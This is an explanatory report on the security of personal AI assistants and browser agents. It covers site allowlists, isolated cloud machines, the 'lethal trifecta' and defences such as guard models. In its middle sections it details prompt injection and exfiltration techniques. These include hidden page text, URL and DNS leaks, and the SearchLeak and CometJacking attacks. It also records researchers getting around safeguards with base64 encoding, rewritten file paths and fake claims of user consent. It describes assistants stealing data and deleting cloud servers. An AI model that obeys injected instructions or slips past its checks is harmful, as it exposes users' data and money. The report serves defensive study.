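# Secure hosting of personal AI assistants: site allowlists, isolated cloud machines and the risks of web agents

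## Personal assistants that browse, and why that is risky

A personal AI assistant uses tools (a web browser, a mailbox, a command line, a payment card) to carry out tasks for one person. Companies sell these assistants as "personal AI agents". A chatbot replies within a conversation. Shivam explains in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* that a personal assistant instead takes a goal from the user, plans the steps and carries them out in other services. It can sort an inbox, return a purchase or watch the price of a flight, and it often keeps working after the user has closed the app.

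To run errands online, an assistant needs access to the user's accounts and has to read web pages and messages written by strangers. This combination is risky because a stranger's text can change what the assistant does while it can open the user's mail or spend the user's money. Developers try to limit the danger by restricting which sites an assistant can visit, running it on an isolated machine, keeping passwords away from the model and asking the user to confirm important steps. Several of these measures also make the assistant less useful, and none covers every case.

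### The main products in late 2026

Users send tasks to Meta's Muse through an app or WhatsApp, and each user's Muse works on its own virtual computer in the cloud. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026 and has since opened it to British adults, free for most uses, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026).

Google's Gemini Spark is now called Tasks. Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* on 17 November that users in six countries could use it for free. On 2 December Google extended the free version to 190 countries and territories, though La Nación's *Gemini Tasks, el agente de IA de Google* (2026) lists the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria as exceptions.

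OpenAI presented its Dots in September 2026. They also have their own cloud computers, and since 2 December they have been available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, including in Europe (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, treats their availability on the $20-a-month Plus tier as the main news of the expansion.

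Unlike the other three, OpenClaw is free, open-source software that users install on their own machine. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, which traces the project's first year, reports that its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026 and that an independent foundation took over the project. Version 2.0, released by September, changed installation, memory and security, among other things, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) documents another release in October.

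### The working loop

A language model only produces text, so the developer of an assistant adds an ordinary program that turns some of that text into actions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides the resulting system into the model, a memory that stores facts and past actions, the tools, and the outside environment on which the tools work. Some tools only fetch information, while others make changes, such as sending an email, writing a file or running a command.

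The program first sends the model one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The program runs the call, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats, often dozens of times, until the model writes a final answer or the program stops for an approval prompt, a request for the user's permission before the assistant takes an action.

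Comparing electricity tariffs is a typical task. Meta advertises Muse for finding a cheaper energy deal, and OpenAI offers a Dot that notices a rise in an internet bill and looks for a better offer. Suppose a user has connected a mailbox and asks, "Look at my old electricity bills and tell me whether I could pay less elsewhere." The model's first tool call searches the mailbox for messages from the current supplier, and the program returns a list of twelve monthly bills. Further calls open the attachments, from which the model takes the household's consumption, postcode, meter type and contract end date. A web search then finds several suppliers and price-comparison sites. The assistant opens them one after another, types the postcode and consumption into their forms and reads the offers.

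The yearly cost of a tariff is the household's consumption times the price per kilowatt-hour, plus 365 times the daily standing charge. With invented but plausible figures, a household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year at 28 pence each, with a standing charge of 55 pence a day, pays £840 plus £200.75, or £1,040.75. A rival tariff at 25 pence per kilowatt-hour and 60 pence a day comes to £969. The assistant reports a saving of about £72 a year and lists the other offers, but it doesn't sign a contract or write to anyone.

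Two features of this harmless task matter for security. First, the comparison requires only a few facts, but the assistant gets them from a mailbox that may hold years of correspondence. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* points out that if users have ever emailed a copy of an identity card, a tax document or a medical record, the assistant can see that too. Second, a programmer fixes the sequence of operations in conventional software, but here the model chooses each step based on what it has read so far, so neither the user nor the developer can say beforehand exactly which sites the assistant will open.

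Kim and colleagues treat this as a general trade-off. They rate assistants on seven scales, including how trustworthy the outside data is, how sensitive the accessible data is, who decides the sequence of steps, and whether memory persists between sessions. More flexibility on any scale makes the system more capable but also gives an attacker more ways to exploit it. A personal assistant with a mailbox, an open browser and a lasting memory is near the flexible end of most of these scales.

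### Where the assistant runs, and what it can reach

Some assistants are built into the user's browser, as in Perplexity's Comet. Websites recognise a signed-in visitor by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every request, and the assistant's requests carry the same cookies as the user's. The assistant therefore needs no password to open any account the user has left signed in. The security team of Brave, a rival browser maker, warned in October 2025 that if a user is signed in to a bank, just asking the assistant to summarise a Reddit post could result in theft. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who collects such cases on his weblog, cites the warning as a reason for his deep scepticism about browser assistants in general.

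An assistant on the user's own computer, such as OpenClaw in its usual form, has wider access. Software normally runs with the rights of the person who installs it, so it can read documents, start programs and contact other devices on the home network. Xataka describes uses that include complete control of a home's automation. The model usually runs on an AI company's servers, so the assistant sends whatever it reads on the computer to that company for processing.

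Muse, Dots and Gemini Tasks work on a separate cloud machine. By default, they cannot access the files on the user's laptop. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, a Dot can access the local machine only with the user's explicit permission. However, it can access everything the user has connected, which may include mail, calendar, shops and stored logins. Running the assistant in the cloud therefore protects the laptop, but a connected mailbox is as exposed as it would be if the assistant ran locally.

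In practice these arrangements overlap. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that since November 2026 users have been able to attach several computers to one Dot and choose which to use for each task. Muse has a companion app for the Mac, and Engadget reports that the columnist Jason Aten found it had synced his text messages, although he was sure he had refused. A Meta executive replied that syncing happens only when the user opts in. On either account, a cloud assistant held data from a private computer without its owner's knowledge.

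A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the software inside it can reach. Two common kinds are containers and virtual machines (VMs). A container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and hardware. A VM is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software typically escapes from a container by exploiting a flaw in the shared kernel. To escape from a VM, it must also defeat the layer that simulates the hardware. Google runs each account's assistant in a VM that no other user shares, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini Tasks, cos'è e come funziona l'assistente AI gratuito di Google*.

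### Why a model can follow a stranger's instructions

Older software has a well-tried way of keeping commands and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer's name in a database, the programmer can send the query and the name separately, so the database never executes the name as a command, whatever characters it contains.

A language model has no such second channel. The developer's rules, the user's request, the bills and the text of every page the assistant has opened arrive as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Developers mark which part came from whom and train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the model learns this preference from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it. The labels can also be wrong. Willison points out that many applications paste outside content into the part of the text that they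 mark as the user's message.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in outside text would not work, because ordinary tasks depend on following some of them. For example, a tariff site may display "Enter your postcode to see prices", and an assistant that ignored this could not retrieve the prices. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can make the wrong ones appear to do so.

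In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in content that the assistant reads, intending the model to follow it as an instruction. Kim and colleagues call the attack indirect when the text is on a web page or in a document that the assistant fetches. The attacker needs no access to the assistant itself, so this is the weakest position to attack from and, in their view, a highly realistic one.

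### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Whether a successful injection leads to theft depends on what else the assistant can do. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. Security engineers use the term exfiltration for sending private data to someone not entitled to it. This kind of theft requires all three conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it, even if the model follows the injected instructions completely.

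The tariff task has all three elements. Users could avoid exposing private data by giving the assistant no mailbox and typing in the postcode and the 3,000 kilowatt-hours by hand, but they would then be doing the tedious part of the work themselves. Some people accept that trade-off. The security expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) that he would love the help but trusts no commercial assistant with his email or bank details. Engadget's writer connected Muse to only two outside accounts, for restaurant bookings and music, and still got price trackers and a recipe book from it.

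Untrusted content is hard to remove. Blocking the comparison sites would defeat the purpose of the task, and the mailbox is also an untrusted source, since anyone who has the address can write to it. Willison doubts that users can keep untrusted content out, because an attacker's words might reach the model by so many routes.

He considers the way out the easiest of the three elements to remove. This is done by controlling egress, the network traffic that leaves the machine on which the assistant runs, often with an allowlist (formerly "whitelist"), which permits listed destinations and refuses all others. This is difficult because there are many ways out. To open a web page, a browser sends the page's address to a server, and that address can include private data, which the server's owner can then read in the logs. A tool for reading the web can therefore also send data, so it supplies two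 of the three elements.

Product settings may block only some of the ways an assistant can send data out. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. Data could still leave through the browser. OpenAI goes further in one mode: when a Dot has no task and does background research in connected apps, it cannot send messages, change content or operate the browser, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. In that mode, it could read the electricity bills but not fill in a tariff form.

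Writers disagree over whether security requires removing an element entirely. An article in *The Economist* in September 2025 argued that AI developers should work like Victorian engineers, who overbuilt their bridges because they could not trust the quality of their iron. Willison accepts the comparison for reliability but rejects it for security because an attacker, unlike bad iron, can keep trying different wording until something works. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts therefore still fails. His argument is strong where attempts take little effort and nobody is watching the assistant. Partial measures can still help by making attacks harder or reducing what a successful attack yields, but they do not guarantee security.

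The trifecta also describes only the theft of data. Kim and colleagues classify risks by the three traditional aims of computer security: confidentiality, integrity (nobody alters data or actions improperly) and availability (systems and data remain usable). Removing one element of the trifecta protects confidentiality, but an assistant that cannot send anything out can still obey an injected instruction to delete a folder of mail or to recommend one seller's product over a better one. An assistant with a payment card but no private data can still buy the wrong thing. False figures on a page can also cause harm without any injected instruction if the assistant bases a financial decision on them.

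Assistants can also cause harm without an attacker. Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to help him sell things on Facebook Marketplace, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Engadget reports that he had approved a message template that included the address and had ticked "allow always" when he meant to allow it once. Software faults can have similar effects. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Muse had delivered a message containing random bank account balances during internal use at Meta. Most of the problems Reuters described reportedly came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

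## How a web page hijacks an assistant and extracts data

A single hostile page is enough for a criminal to steal the user's data during the electricity-tariff task. Suppose a criminal runs a price-comparison site that looks like its competitors and appears in the same search results. As before, the user has connected a mailbox and asks whether the household could pay less for electricity elsewhere.

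### The attack step by step

The attacker first has to put text where the assistant will read it, such as on the attacker's own site, in a review on someone else's site or in a paid advertisement. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study that exposes web agents to hostile pages in a test environment, assumes an attacker with no privileged access to the user's machine or browser profile. Such an attacker doesn't need to know who the victim will be. At this stage, the user sees only that the assistant is visiting comparison sites.

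The page looks like an ordinary comparison site, with prices and a form for the postcode. It also contains a passage that the browser doesn't display, in which the attacker tells AI assistants that an accurate quotation requires the full text of the last twelve bills, and that they should copy it from the user's email into the form. The attacker controls the wording but can't force the model to obey. The model is more likely to obey if the instructions stay close to the user's task. Here, the assistant has already opened the bills, and a request for more of their contents seems to help the comparison. *Grand Theft Atlas*, a report by the security company Zenity Labs on attacks against OpenAI's Atlas browser, calls this merging of the attacker's goal with the user's request "intent collision".

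If the model complies, its next tool call searches the mailbox. The attacker needs no access of their own, because the user has already given the assistant access to the mailbox. The email provider receives a valid request, just like the one the assistant made for the user a few minutes earlier. Someone reading the activity log would see a second mailbox search, which wouldn't seem unusual in a task about bills.

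The assistant then pastes the bills into the form and submits it. The attacker can use any web server to store the submitted data. The bills reveal a name, a home address, an account number and perhaps some payment details. The user sees that the assistant has filled in a form on a comparison site, as it did on the legitimate sites. The assistant finishes the comparison and reports the £72 saving, and the user has no reason to suspect anything.

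### Where the instructions can sit

The simplest place for an attacker's instructions is the visible text of a page, which works if nobody is watching. Hiding the text takes little more effort. A page's author can mark an element as invisible, print white letters on a white background, or use metadata that browsers normally don't show, such as the page description and the alternative text for images. Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the assistant reads the page. Some assistants read the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, and others work from screenshots.

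Roesner and Kohlbrenner, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, found in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) that ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome read hidden elements, while the assistants in Brave, Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Comet did not. All seven read text further down the page than the user had scrolled, so an attacker can often put the instructions near the bottom without hiding them.

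An attacker can draw the instruction into a picture, so an assistant that reads only screenshots can still be hijacked. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average compromise rates above 90 per cent on both agent interfaces it tested. Pages that worked against one agent also worked against others, so an attacker could develop an image on one product and use it on another.

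Attackers can plant instructions on someone else's site through comments, reviews and advertisements. Websites have long filtered program code out of comments, but an injected instruction consists of ordinary words. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that such a filter might pass a harmless-looking comment that tells an assistant to click a certain button. A site's good reputation is therefore little evidence that the text its visitors post is safe.

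An email or calendar invitation from anyone can bring text to the assistant without any browsing. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of the company's attacks on five browsers, describes an invitation that looked like a real meeting request. When the user asked Comet to accept it, hidden instructions in the invitation sent the assistant to the attacker's site, which held a second set of instructions. This two-stage design keeps the invitation short and lets the attacker change the second set later.

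Attackers can also place instructions in skills, the packages of instructions and code that users install to teach an assistant a new task. Zenity (2026) found that criminals had copied legitimate skills in a public registry, waited until the copies had built up a clean record, and then added instructions to search developers' computers for passwords and keys. The affected family of skills had well over a million installs, though that figure doesn't show how many people lost anything. Vercel, which runs the registry, and GitHub removed the listings within hours of the disclosure.

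Finally, an attacker can put the instruction in a web address. Many services let a link open a page with a search already typed in, and the address holds the search text in a part called a URL parameter. If an assistant treats that text as a request from its user, whoever writes the link can give the assistant orders.

### How the data gets out

The query string, the part of the address after the question mark, can also carry data out. It often holds search terms or a postcode. If the model writes the contents of an email there, opening the address sends them to the attacker's server. In Zenity's attack on Comet, an ordinary page load sent out private files from the victim's computer in this way.

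An automatically loaded image can also leak data without the assistant visiting anything. Many assistants can include images in their replies, and the app fetches each image from its address as soon as the reply appears. An injected instruction can make the model write an image address that contains private data, and the app sends that data to the server when it fetches the image. The user may see a broken image or nothing at all.

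Forms can carry far more data than a web address because they send it in the body of the request. They can also deceive an assistant that has received no injected instruction. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a proposal for safer approval prompts, describes forms with hidden fields and forms that send their contents to a different site from the one on screen. When the assistant submits such a form at the user's request, the attacker receives the data or the money.

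An assistant that can write emails or chat messages can send data directly to the attacker. Changing sharing settings can also give the attacker access, and is easier to overlook. In Zenity's demonstrations, Claude in Chrome shared a victim's whole Google Drive, and Atlas added the attacker to a private code repository on GitHub. The assistants contacted only Google and GitHub, and the attacker could then collect the files with an ordinary account.

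A redirect is a server's reply that sends the browser to another address. Browsers follow redirects automatically, so a check of only the first address can approve a link to a trusted site that redirects to the attacker's server. To exploit this, the attacker needs a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors to any address named in the link, and careless developers do leave such pages open.

The least visible way to send stolen data out is through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Before connecting to a site, a machine sends the full name to a DNS server, which forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that server and have the assistant look up a name that begins with the stolen data. A name can have at most 253 characters, so a lookup is better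 suited to sending a password or a security code than a year of bills. A firewall that blocks only the connection doesn't prevent this, because the lookup happens first.

### SearchLeak and CometJacking

Two attacks on commercial assistants started from a link and needed no hostile page. The search tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise looks through an employee's email, calendar and company files. *SearchLeak* (2026), Varonis' report on its own discovery, describes three weaknesses in this tool that were harmful only in combination.

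The search page accepted a query in its web address, and Copilot followed the query as an instruction. An attacker could therefore send a link to a genuine Microsoft address containing instructions to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that converted dangerous images in replies into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.

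The last obstacle was Microsoft's content security policy, a list that tells the browser where a site's pages may load images and code from. The list excluded the attacker's server but included Microsoft's own search engine, Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches any picture whose address it receives. The victim's browser contacted Bing, as the policy allowed, and Bing's server then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the email title.

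The attacker needed only a link and a server they controlled, and the victim had to click once. Copilot paused briefly and might then show an odd reply, but by then the data had been sent. An email's subject line alone can be valuable, since many companies put login codes there. The example in Varonis' report extracts a single subject line, though Varonis says the method could also reach message contents, meeting notes and internal files. The Next Web went beyond that example when it wrote that one click "could have drained your inbox". Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, rated it critical and has since fixed it.

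CometJacking, which the browser-security company LayerX reported to Perplexity in August 2025, exploited a similar feature in the Comet browser. A link could open a conversation with a question already entered. A parameter in the link set the source for the answer, and any unrecognised value made the assistant read from its memory of the user instead of searching the web. In LayerX's tests, one such link made the assistant copy all messages from a connected email account and send them to the researchers' server. Another collected calendar invitations.

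Perplexity had safeguards against sending sensitive data out. The researchers got past them by having the assistant first convert the data into base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 plain characters. Anyone can reverse it without a key, but the result no longer looks like an email. Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". The security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, citing the attack as a reason why AI systems are not ready to be personal assistants.

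In both cases, the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's request. Training a model to trust its user more than a web page does not help against this, and probably makes the attack easier.

### What happens to the same-origin policy

Since 1995, browsers have used the same-origin policy to stop one website from reading another's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in an address, so it is roughly one website. A user can therefore open a dubious page while their bank account is open in another tab, and the page can't read the balance. The policy also covers frames, which are pages embedded in other pages, as many advertisements are.

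The policy restricts the code that websites run. An assistant is not part of any website, and it uses the user's sign-ins to read and click wherever the user could. It can therefore carry data from one site to another, like a person copying and pasting, without the browser blocking it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how far this goes in seven browsers in January and February 2026. They built pages on two domains with sentences saying, for example, that Alice likes cats, then asked each assistant to summarise a page or list Alice's favourite animals. The answers showed which frames and tabs the assistant had read. Further tests covered hidden text, password fields, typing into forms and memory. They recorded what each assistant did, but often couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the browser's design or the model's training. The difference matters because better wording may overcome a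 trained refusal.

| Browser and assistant | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a password hidden behind dots | Types into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if signed in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, in Auto Browse |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | No | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
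| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The browsers in the first four rows can read one site and write to another, the two abilities that an attack across sites requires. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Firefox, at the other extreme, sent the assistant only the text of the main page, in a prompt that the user could see, so the assistant could not detect that the page contained frames. Edge was strict about frames but freely read several open tabs from different sites.

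The researchers carried out the theft on Atlas in Agent Mode in both directions between a page and a frame embedded in it. In one version, the outer page took the contents of a frame from another site. This is less worrying, since most sites with private data block other sites from embedding them or don't keep the user logged in there. In the other version, the frame took the contents of the page around it, as if an advertisement next to an inbox had copied the emails.

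OpenAI declined the report because it contained no full prompt injection attack from start to finish. That objection is accurate. In the study's basic obedience test, the user's own prompt told the assistant to do what the page instructed. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. But the researchers wanted to learn what happens once an injection succeeds, and they say openly that they did not try to develop a sophisticated one. OpenAI also already had evidence that injections could succeed against Atlas, because Zenity had sent it working ones on 11 January, before the Washington tests began.

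Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not replied, but according to a later University of Washington news article, Perplexity also declined the report.

An injected instruction could also make any of the four assistants submit a form on another site in the user's name. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, which the researchers consider the most dangerous ability. Several assistants mixed up facts from different sites in their memory. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, collected from pages on different domains. A fake bank page could use this to plant a false telephone number without any injected instruction, and the assistant might repeat the number weeks later when the user asks how to reach the bank.

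The paper ends with advice to avoid such browsers for now. On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend caution and warn particularly against Claude for Chrome. Developers may be able to restore the separation between sites. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a guard added to the open-source browser BrowserOS. The guard reduced violations to zero in a benchmark built by its developers, but that result doesn't show how it would fare against attackers who study it. It slowed the browser by about 2 to 6 per cent, with no significant loss in completed tasks.

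### Pages that deceive without giving orders

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* criticises earlier research for covering only prompt injection and omitting the tricks that criminals have long used on people. The study lists 20 attacks, some from the traditional web and some specific to language models, and implements 18 of them. Ten older web threats reappeared, often in a stronger form, when an assistant read untrusted pages. In a further test, the 14 attacks tested also worked across four major language models from several companies, so one developer's training is unlikely to be the cause.

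The study treats the assistant as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that uses its legitimate powers for the wrong party. The assistant can't reliably tell a step the task requires from one a fraudster has added. Most people have learned to distrust a sudden download or a window that asks for their card number, but an assistant may treat either as part of the task.

*Harness Matters* (2026) includes such deceptive designs in its tests alongside injected instructions. Some create time pressure, and others show fake reviews or user numbers. The attacker may want the assistant to enter a card number, download a suspicious file or grant a permission such as camera access. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) attributes the weakness to the fact that web agents plan each step from unverified page content.

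In the tariff task, a fraudulent site could show a countdown and an invented price of 19 pence per kilowatt-hour, available only to customers who enter their bank details at once. A filter that searches for injected instructions would find nothing, because the page would contain no hidden text and no sentence addressed to an AI system.

### Zenity's attacks, and harm without theft

Zenity presented its attacks on five browsers at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. It calls them "zero-click" because the victim does nothing beyond giving the assistant an ordinary task. The company sells security for AI agents and announced $125 million in new funding the same week, so it has an interest in alarming results. Its demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but its reports give no success rates.

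The attack on Claude in Chrome began with one malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox. According to Zenity, the attack copied the victim's Gmail and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts by resetting the passwords, even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Perplexity's Comet read files on the victim's computer and, through an unlocked password manager, gave the attacker all the stored passwords. Perplexity blocked access to local files, but the researchers got around the block twice by writing the file addresses differently.

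Other attacks went through localhost, the address a computer uses to reach programs running on itself. Developers often leave such programs without a password because outsiders can't connect to them. But an assistant in the browser can connect to them, and Zenity's researchers used this to gain full control of a computer with Comet and also with Gemini. Edge's assistant damaged an entire database. A few months earlier, the Washington researchers had found that Edge's assistant couldn't even type into a page, so Zenity must have tested a newer version or a different mode.

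Zenity Labs calls Atlas "the most hardened agentic browser" it has tested, though it was among the riskier products in the Washington study. These judgements are compatible because Atlas gives its assistant a great deal of power but surrounds it with many checks. Firefox and Brave, which are not among Zenity's five browsers, give their assistants little power.

The report on Atlas describes how those checks failed. The researchers placed a comment under a popular post on X and waited for a user to ask Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned there. The comment led Atlas to a site that presented the attacker's steps as part of the registration. One filter judged each screenful separately, so the researchers spread their instructions over a long page. Another was weaker in Hebrew than in English. A third checked whether the user meant to visit a sensitive site, but only when Atlas was about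 to navigate there. Finally, OpenAI's standing instructions required Atlas to ask before sending a message, so the researchers wrote in the injected text that the user had already agreed. Atlas then sent a phishing message to every contact in the victim's WhatsApp account.

The attack could cause harm without extracting any private data. The recipients got a fraudulent message from someone they knew, and the victim had to explain it to all of them.

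In a second attack, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it would not press the final purchase button. The program's code blocked that step, and after several days in which no form of persuasion worked, the researchers stopped trying to get past it. Instead, they had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. The block did not cover purchases made through Rufus, and the order went through.

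OpenAI acknowledged the report in February and said it was actively working on resistance to such attacks. When SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* covered the findings in August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had patched the flaws. Zenity doesn't expect a simple fix, because the product is meant to read content and act on it.

The most destructive result came from false entries planted in the browser history. A single click by the user or the assistant could let an attacker's page add these entries, which the assistant later treated as facts about the user. They remain until someone clears the history by hand. After reading them, Gemini deleted running servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. Blocking unknown destinations would not have stopped the commands, because they went to a company the victim used every day.

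## How often models and filters stop injected instructions

A developer can try to stop an attack when the assistant reads it. One way is to train the model to ignore instructions in web pages and emails. Another is to scan incoming text with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "suspicious". A third is to run a guard model, a second AI model that inspects each page alongside the assistant and can stop the assistant before it acts. All three rely on a model to recognise attacks, so they all make errors, and the error rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

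### Training the assistant to resist

Developers begin by attacking their own model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an attacking language model writes injections and places them in the emails and documents of simulated tasks. The developer keeps the injections that work and trains the assistant on tasks that contain them. In supervised training, the assistant learns to repeat the steps it took on the same page without the injection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task with the injection present and earns a reward of 1 if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.

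The reward has to include the user's task, because otherwise the assistant could earn it by giving up whenever a page looked suspicious. Even so, training can make an assistant less useful. In the researchers' experiments, a small Llama model finished 40 per cent of harmless tasks before training, 26 to 30 per cent after reinforcement learning and only about 16 per cent after supervised training. A Qwen model's completion rate fell much less. One possible cause is that the model gets a single score for the whole task, which doesn't show which step was wrong. The score is zero if the model obeys the attacker and also if it stops too early.

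*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trains its models against. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the attacker and several defending models learn at the same time, so each side faces a stronger opponent as training goes on. OpenAI has used the resulting attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3. An early version of the attacker discovered a trick OpenAI named "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time. The trick now fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 per cent of the time, and OpenAI measured no loss of general ability.

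### Classifiers and guard models

Filters leave the assistant's model unchanged and check what goes into it or what it is about to do. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Auto Mode uses one layer to scan incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and another to block dangerous actions. Microsoft combines a detector, Prompt Shields, with "spotlighting", a technique for setting untrusted text apart from the rest of the input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

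A filter can block an attack but also keep the assistant from finishing its task. PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, discards any email or document it flags, including the information the assistant needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the training method of He and colleagues. However, the assistant using PromptGuard finished only 16 per cent of the users' tasks, compared with 58 per cent for the trained assistant. In the electricity-tariff task, a single injected comment could make the filter discard a whole page of offers. Someone could plant such a comment on a competitor's page to keep assistants from reading it.

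Filters also raise false alarms because tutorials and support pages contain many harmless instructions. If a filter is a language model, it reads the same hostile text as the assistant, so an attacker can include instructions for it too.

### WARD, a guard model for web agents

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve these problems with a small guard model that runs in parallel with a browsing agent. The guard model receives the user's request, the page's HTML and a screenshot. The screenshot lets it detect instructions drawn in an image, and the HTML lets it detect text that the browser doesn't display. It reports whether the page contains an attack, where the attack is and what the attacker wants.

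The researchers trained the guard in three stages. The first used 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms, such as email and social media. About half were harmless, but many of these also contained an added pop-up, banner or comment, so that the guard wouldn't treat every such element as an attack.

The second stage dealt with attacks on the guard itself. The researchers took 10,500 malicious examples and added text meant to manipulate the guard's verdict, such as a request to ignore suspicious content. They mixed in the same number of harmless examples.

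In the third stage, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote new attacks. A validator rejected any that were unrealistic or didn't serve the attacker's goal. If the guard caught an attack, the attacking model received the guard's reasoning and could try again, up to five times per example. The researchers ran three cycles of this process, each time retraining the guard on the attacks that got through.

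The smaller of WARD's two versions caught 99.6 per cent of attacks in tests on sites and platforms that weren't in its training data, and 99.1 per cent of its alarms were correct. It also caught every attack in four collections from other researchers. In one of these, attacks had succeeded against two unguarded agents 34 and 77 per cent of the time, and WARD reduced both rates to zero.

Those attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers also tested attacks on the guard itself, inserting fake verdicts in its own output format, with labels such as "Benign". Without its second training stage, the guard caught as few as 17 per cent of the malicious pages in one collection, while the full version caught them all.

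An adaptive attacker with ten attempts per page got past WARD on up to 5.6 per cent of pages. This test used new sites but the same attacking model and method as the training, because the researchers knew of no established benchmark for adaptive attacks on web agents. They also tested WARD with an outside framework, PIArena, in which GPT-5.1 rewrote attacks over several generations. These attacks had an average success rate of about 3 per cent against WARD, 46 per cent against the detector DataSentinel and 92 per cent against PromptGuard. This is good evidence that WARD also resists attackers it wasn't trained against, though the PIArena tasks involved answering questions, summarising and writing code, with no browsing.

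WARD raised a false alarm on about 0.3 per cent of harmless steps, which caused the agent to fail roughly three of 802 tasks. It took just over two seconds to check each page, less time than any of the agents it accompanied took. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss attacks that change a page's pixels too subtly for a person to notice. Such attacks are harder to carry out because the attacker needs access to the agent's model or a similar one.

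### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the additional safeguards it uses in products. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is in some cases more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

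The July 2026 percentages for Opus 5 are therefore a rough guide to its successor. The Decoder reports the browser results, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. For older models, VentureBeat gives results for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, and Anthropic has published a test of its browser extension with Opus 4.5.

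| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attacker adapted? | Added safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | Off | 3.7% |
| Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | On | 0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 1 | Unclear | Unclear | 0.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | Unclear | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | Unclear | 20.0% |
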